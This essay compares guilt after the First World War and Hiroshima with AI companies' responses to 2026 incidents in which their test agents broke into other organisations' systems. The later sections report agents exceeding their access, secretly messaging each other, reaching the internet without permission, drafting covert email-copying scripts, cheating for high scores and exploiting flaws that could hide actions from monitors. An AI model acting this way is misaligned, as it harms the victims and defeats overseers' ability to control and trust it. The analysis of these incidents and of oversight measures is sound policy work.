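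In August 1945 American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed well over 100,000 people. Oppenheimer met Truman that October and, by the usual account, irritated him by saying that he felt he had blood on his hands. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) faults Oppenheimer for failing to explain effectively why international control mattered. Oppenheimer's remark to Truman expressed guilt but gave him no argument for international control, and Truman himself had made the decision that Oppenheimer seemed to regret.

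In a 1947 lecture, published as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin; and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose." Time's *Expiation* treated the sentence as a frank admission of guilt, but observed that scientists vigorously denied any responsibility for the war. The sentence is vaguer than a confession, since he named nothing in it that the physicists should have refused to do. He also said it after the attempt at international control had failed, so it cannot explain that attempt.

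Other scientists reacted in very different ways. Szilard wrote a story in 1949 in which he imagined himself as a war criminal. Edward Teller, who had worked at Los Alamos, campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. We're History's *We Have Passed the Stage of Amateur Evil* describes a letter that Eugene Cotton wrote to his wife on the day of the Hiroshima bombing. Cotton was ashamed that respected physicists had used "our science" to make such a weapon, and he thought the people who had made it were "unaffected and unmoved".

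In the autumn of 1945, many of the Manhattan Project's scientists organised a political movement. They told the public that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, that no effective defence existed, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation, according to a summary of Smith's *A peril and a hope* (1965). They acted out of guilt but also, as the American Physical Society describes, out of alarm at the May-Johnson bill, which threatened people who broke its secrecy rules with up to ten years in prison. Many physicists thought the bill endangered their whole discipline. They lobbied successfully against it, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission to control atomic energy, although strict secrecy remained. The scientists also campaigned for international control, which needed the Soviet Union's consent.

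### Why international control failed in 1946

Oppenheimer had more influence by giving technical advice than by expressing guilt. In early 1946 he led the consultants who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the State Department. The report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run all the plants that could make material for bombs. A country with such a plant of its own would be breaking the agreement, so inspectors would not have to guess what it intended to do with the plant. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, not on immediate punishment.

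Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the American proposal, changed it by adding penalties that no country could veto in the UN Security Council. Under his version, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons first, and arrange the controls afterwards.

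Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Even if both preferred a world without atomic weapons to an arms race, each had reason to refuse the other's plan unless it trusted the other to do its part afterwards. Their conduct did not build that trust, as the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946 while the Soviet Union was working on its own, which it tested in 1949.

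Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up any hope it had. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that support for such plans can be cynical. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the proposal an early and serious attempt. The attempt may have been serious even if some of its support was cynical, because Oppenheimer's consultants could be sincere while some officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

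Smithsonian Magazine partly blames the scientists for not fully supporting a publicity campaign that might have persuaded Truman to negotiate further. But American public opinion had no comparable influence over Stalin, and if failure really was overdetermined, a better campaign would probably not have prevented it.

Guilt may explain why some physicists gave so much of their time to the cause, but it does not explain what governments did. Many scientists felt no guilt, and those who did could not commit the United States, let alone the Soviet Union, to a treaty.

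### Pugwash and the test ban of 1963

After leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat moved into medical physics, where he could be sure his research would help people. He also worked with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who issued a manifesto with Albert Einstein in 1955 calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. The first conference took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, and the Pugwash Conferences became a regular meeting place for Soviet and Western scientists. Rotblat and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, as Holdren notes in *Retrospective*.

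Admirers credit Pugwash with a part in the treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The claim is plausible but easy to exaggerate. In 1962 scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", to detect underground explosions with fewer visits from foreign inspectors. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left out of the treaty the underground tests that the black boxes were meant to detect. They could detect most of the tests they did ban without placing stations on one another's territory.

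Governments also had other reasons to sign. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two superpowers close to war. Pugwash may have helped by letting scientists who advised rival governments learn one another's arguments, but the meetings were private, so their influence is hard to measure. The connection to guilt is even weaker, because many participants had never worked on the bomb and Rotblat had left before it was finished.

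The test ban and the International Atomic Energy Agency were both partial measures. Governments founded the agency in 1957 with much weaker powers than those of the authority proposed in 1946. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests, as a lesson for superintelligent AI, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. But the race can continue under partial measures. After 1963 the superpowers tested underground, and their arsenals kept growing. Limiting one way of training AI could likewise lead developers to use another.

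### How the two cases compare with AI

| | Germany after 1918 | Atomic scientists after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who assigned responsibility** | The victorious powers | Mostly the scientists themselves |
| **Whether they accepted it** | The government denied it, and many Germans accepted it decades later | Some did and many did not |
| **Whether they could sign an agreement** | Yes | No, they could only advise and lobby |
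| **Whether a workable agreement existed** | Yes, at Locarno in 1925 | Not in 1946, but a partial one in 1963 |

Germany signed the Locarno treaties while denying guilt, and the physicists who felt remorse could not produce a treaty that both Truman and Stalin would accept. In these cases, agreement seems to have depended more on the terms than on anyone accepting blame. This is weak evidence for a general rule. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is in some ways a single observation, which one large shock could have changed.

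Some leaders in 1914 thought they could win the war they were risking. No developer would win if humanity lost control of AI, so a better understanding of the danger should deter AI developers more than it would have deterred those leaders. But a company training a model is much harder to see than an army mobilising. In 1919 the Allies could impose their verdict on a defeated enemy, whereas after an AI catastrophe there might be no victor, and the governments assigning the blame might have encouraged the race themselves.

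The atomic scientists worked for a government that could continue the work without them. In AI, some of the people who express the most concern run the leading companies. A chief executive who felt guilty could postpone a model, whereas Oppenheimer could only advise Truman, so individual guilt might affect AI more than it affected the bomb. Unlike the physicists, though, the executive would have to answer to investors and worry about competitors.

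Most of the other differences Zaidi and Dafoe list make AI harder to control. AI is already valuable throughout the economy, it is harder to monitor, and new developers face lower barriers than builders of atomic bombs did. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from more of them, but there is no obvious point at which greater AI capability stops being useful. The negotiators of 1946 had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, while AI developers may have to agree on limits before any comparable disaster. On the other hand, today's great powers know more about one another than Truman's and Stalin's governments did, and Zaidi and Dafoe think these powers' interests are less directly opposed.

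## How have AI developers acted after incidents they caused?

In the summer of 2026, several leading AI companies learned that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. They had to decide what to admit, whom to blame and whether to slow down while their rivals kept working. The harm was tiny compared with the First World War or Hiroshima, so the incidents can't show how developers would act after a catastrophe. But unlike the experiments on guilt, they involve the companies that are racing.

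### Who admitted what

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to the attack a day later, and said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its part when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

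OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and emphasized how capable the models had become. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that the incident "should never have occurred" and described the company's mistakes. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know this. They fixed the immediate fault and let the tests resume, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

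Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

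Meta disclosed less. In August it confirmed The Information's report that one of its models had breached another company during a test, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). Meta did not name the company or explain what the model had changed there. Google has also acknowledged an incident of its own.

| | How the incident became public | Main cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
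| **OpenAI** | The victim announced the attack, and OpenAI admitted its part five days later | Misaligned models, missing safeguards and a slow response to warnings |
| **Anthropic** | Anthropic searched its records and announced what it found | A misconfigured outside test, weak checks and misaligned models |
| **Meta** | A news outlet reported it, and Meta confirmed the report | A mistake by Irregular, the firm running the test |
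| **Google** | Google acknowledged it | A misconfigured test |

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and introduced a process for staff to report such problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Nine days later, it said it was reviewing cases in which agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. California alleges that OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

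Some victims found the evidence themselves, including the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It discovered that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits, which no reader saw, and sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to an outage in May. The foundation's technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, said OpenAI admits that its agents are unpredictable but must also accept responsibility for preventing and monitoring the risk, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026).

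### Models, testers and managers

OpenAI and Anthropic both put part of the blame on their models, which they said were misaligned. This does not excuse the companies, because they trained the models. OpenAI also found that it had given its agents tasks they could hardly pass honestly. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack.

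Ignorance is a weak excuse here too. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many of its models but had not applied that monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By Thompson's standard, ignorance excuses the executives only if they had no reason to expect a mistake of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

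Anthropic accepted some of the blame for the July incidents and passed some of it on. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the incidents happened in an outside tester's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, and that Anthropic's internal security played no part. But it concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence and had overlooked tests run by outsiders. Anthropic had also told the models they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they were attacking were real. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

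Meta's spokesperson blamed Irregular's configuration and stressed that the model had not escaped from a closed environment. That may be accurate, but Meta built the model and chose Irregular to test it.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, thinks the race helped cause the attack. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. His office considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). But measuring how well a model can hack is itself safety work, and doing it properly may require removing safeguards. OpenAI failed in how it contained and monitored the test. It may have neglected those precautions to save time, but no court has examined that claim yet.

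Anthropic provides more direct evidence that speed mattered, at least in its own case. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

To see what such flaws could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model would attack outside systems to get a high score, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that careless training can produce such conduct, but not how much of the conduct in the real incidents came from the flaws Anthropic had missed.

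An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Other companies did have incidents, but this does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility for its own. Tom's Guide also notes that OpenAI's agents got around restrictions, whereas the other three companies traced their incidents to tests that someone had left connected to the internet.

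The reply is more defensive than OpenAI's August report. We would expect this from the experiments on national guilt, because this time the accusation came from outside. But the company's lawyers would have advised a defensive reply whatever anyone there felt.

### The pauses and how they ended

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

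OpenAI began a second pause in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company also expected to have to pause again.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a pause that it counted as 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. The pause was more than a gesture because it uncovered real dangers.

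Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised it to do.

| Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI's first training pause** | Ended after two weeks |
| **OpenAI's hold on its largest training run** | Ended on 28 August |
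| **OpenAI's second training pause** | Ended on 1 October |
| **OpenAI's October release of GPT-6.1 Astra** | Shelved in September |
| **Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests of unreleased models** | Ended by 31 August |
| **Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training environments** | Mostly ended by 31 August, with some still paused then |

Anthropic added a system that blocks a model's attempts to leave a test and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and watch it in real time.

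OpenAI's two training pauses took up a total of 25 of the 72 days between its first admission and 1 October, though they covered different kinds of work. The company still released new products. AFP reported that it began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, about six weeks after the admission. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* remarks that AI companies keep calling for a slowdown but never seem to follow through. That is too harsh, given the pauses, but no company has yet stopped long enough to lose its place in the race.

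The corrections also did not work at once. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that OpenAI detected the September breakout within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. A month earlier, OpenAI had told its staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. If the allegation is true and this alert counted as severe, the company missed its own deadline by an hour and a half.

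### People who spoke of their own part

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 and told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. This is the replaceability argument, but Hinton called it an excuse, which suggests that it did not entirely convince him.

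After winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told reporters that there are two kinds of regret. One is guilt over doing something you knew was wrong, and the other is regret over a choice you would make again but that may turn out badly. He said he had only the second kind, so even one of the best-known expressions of remorse in AI is not an admission of guilt.

NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Giving up a stake two months before Anthropic's record share sale is strong evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't show that he felt guilty about his own work, since he may have left only out of fear of what the industry will do. Amodei published his call for a slowdown within days, though there is no evidence that Coxon's departure prompted it.

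The companies' statements are even harder to interpret. OpenAI expressed regret and conceded a failure when it said the incident should never have occurred, but we can't infer from this whether anyone who wrote or approved the statement felt guilty. Altman's remark about experiencing the breach "viscerally" comes closer to describing an emotion, but that emotion may not be guilt.

### Was it guilt?

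Guilt would explain much of what the companies did after the incidents, but so would fear of another accident, of lawsuits or of damage to their reputation, or a wish to reassure investors before selling shares. These motives are easier to tell apart where they would lead a company to act differently.

A company that mainly wanted to prevent another accident would pause until its safeguards were ready, then start again. OpenAI said it would do this and, as far as outsiders can tell, it did. Guilt might have led it to give up more, such as whatever time it had gained through its earlier haste. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also fits a fear of accidents, because the model had failed the tests meant to show it was controllable.

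Anthropic's actions before July support the same conclusion. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model had learned to cheat. In the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and delayed most new features. It did both before it knew of any of the breaches, so it cannot have been making amends for them. Concern about future harm was evidently enough for the company to accept some delay.

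In the research on guilt, the strongest effects were on how people treat those they have harmed. OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate the attack and gave it access to a programme that offers powerful models to defenders. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he was grateful for the collaboration. OpenAI later notified more than 100 other organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. These steps helped the victims, but they didn't cost OpenAI much, and a company worried about liability would have taken them too. None of these companies is known to have voluntarily paid a victim compensation.

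The companies were under different amounts of pressure to disclose, which makes their disclosures more revealing. OpenAI confessed quickly, but Hugging Face was already investigating the attack and might have traced it. Meta spoke only after journalists had the story. Anthropic searched for failures that no outsider had reported and published them a week after starting the search. This is the best evidence in these cases of a motive beyond avoiding embarrassment. But after OpenAI's admission, regulators were likely to ask every developer about similar incidents, and Anthropic would have looked worse if it had waited to be asked.

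Legal pressure on OpenAI grew over the following months. A group of state attorneys general demanded answers from the company in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, and California issued a subpoena in October. These actions came too late to explain the July admission, although any company whose software had broken into another firm could foresee legal trouble. Axios reported that an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so that inquiry cannot have been a response to it.

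OpenAI has published some information that legal caution would have given it reason to withhold. Its August report described warnings it had missed, and Bonta now accuses it of missing or ignoring such signs. On 18 November, two days after he sued, it disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so no victim would have complained. But California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control while telling investigators of more than 80. Some of the others may have been too minor to announce, but the difference suggests that the company was more open when it faced legal demands.

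The penalties in the lawsuit may cost OpenAI little. California is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is far too small to affect a race for transformative AI. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any improper profits, which could hurt the company much more.

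Planned share sales could have pushed the companies either to pause or to carry on. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing for market dominance before listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A pause delays products that investors want, but another breach just before a listing could be worse. According to the same article, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft. The AI companies have been more open than Boeing was, though Meta only slightly so.

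Fear of another accident, together with legal and commercial self-interest, could explain nearly everything the companies are known to have done. Guilt may also have motivated some of the engineers and managers who argued for the pauses.

### Did they work with their rivals?

OpenAI's disclosure did help its competitors. It prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done the same, and Anthropic later used the published details to build simulations for its models and thanked OpenAI for sharing them. Anthropic could instead have treated the attack as proof that OpenAI was careless and that Anthropic needed to stay ahead. As suggested in the discussion of Tan's model, accidents may encourage caution when developers blame a technology they all use.

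But it is much easier for companies to share information about accidents than to slow down together. Anthropic distinguishes a slowdown within one company from one across the field, and describes its own measures as the first kind. It supports a joint mechanism but thinks this needs government help. OpenAI likewise wrote that the whole industry needs to pay attention to the risks, but its pauses applied only to itself. No company made its pause part of an agreement, or offered to extend it if a rival also stopped.

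Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had held back a model because of safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

Even a rival that wanted to match OpenAI's second pause would have had trouble doing so, because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). A rival that waited for the announcement would have paused about three weeks longer than OpenAI did.

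Outside evaluators could have revealed the truth if they had had enough access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that, for the August investigation, OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved channel that week. But the period excluded May and June, when OpenAI's staff missed the early warnings, so the evaluators could assess the agents' conduct better than the managers'. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's report on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, by law if necessary.

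METR had already made a similar proposal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asked companies to log every such incident and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major developers, so a shared log could show whether one company was unusually careless.

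In November, OpenAI gave four organisations, including METR, deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see unfinished models, source code and training data where their work requires it, and that OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House accord. ITPro attributes the step to political pressure, but it is still the closest the company has come to helping its rivals trust it. METR and Redwood had shown the value of such access a month earlier by reporting a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.
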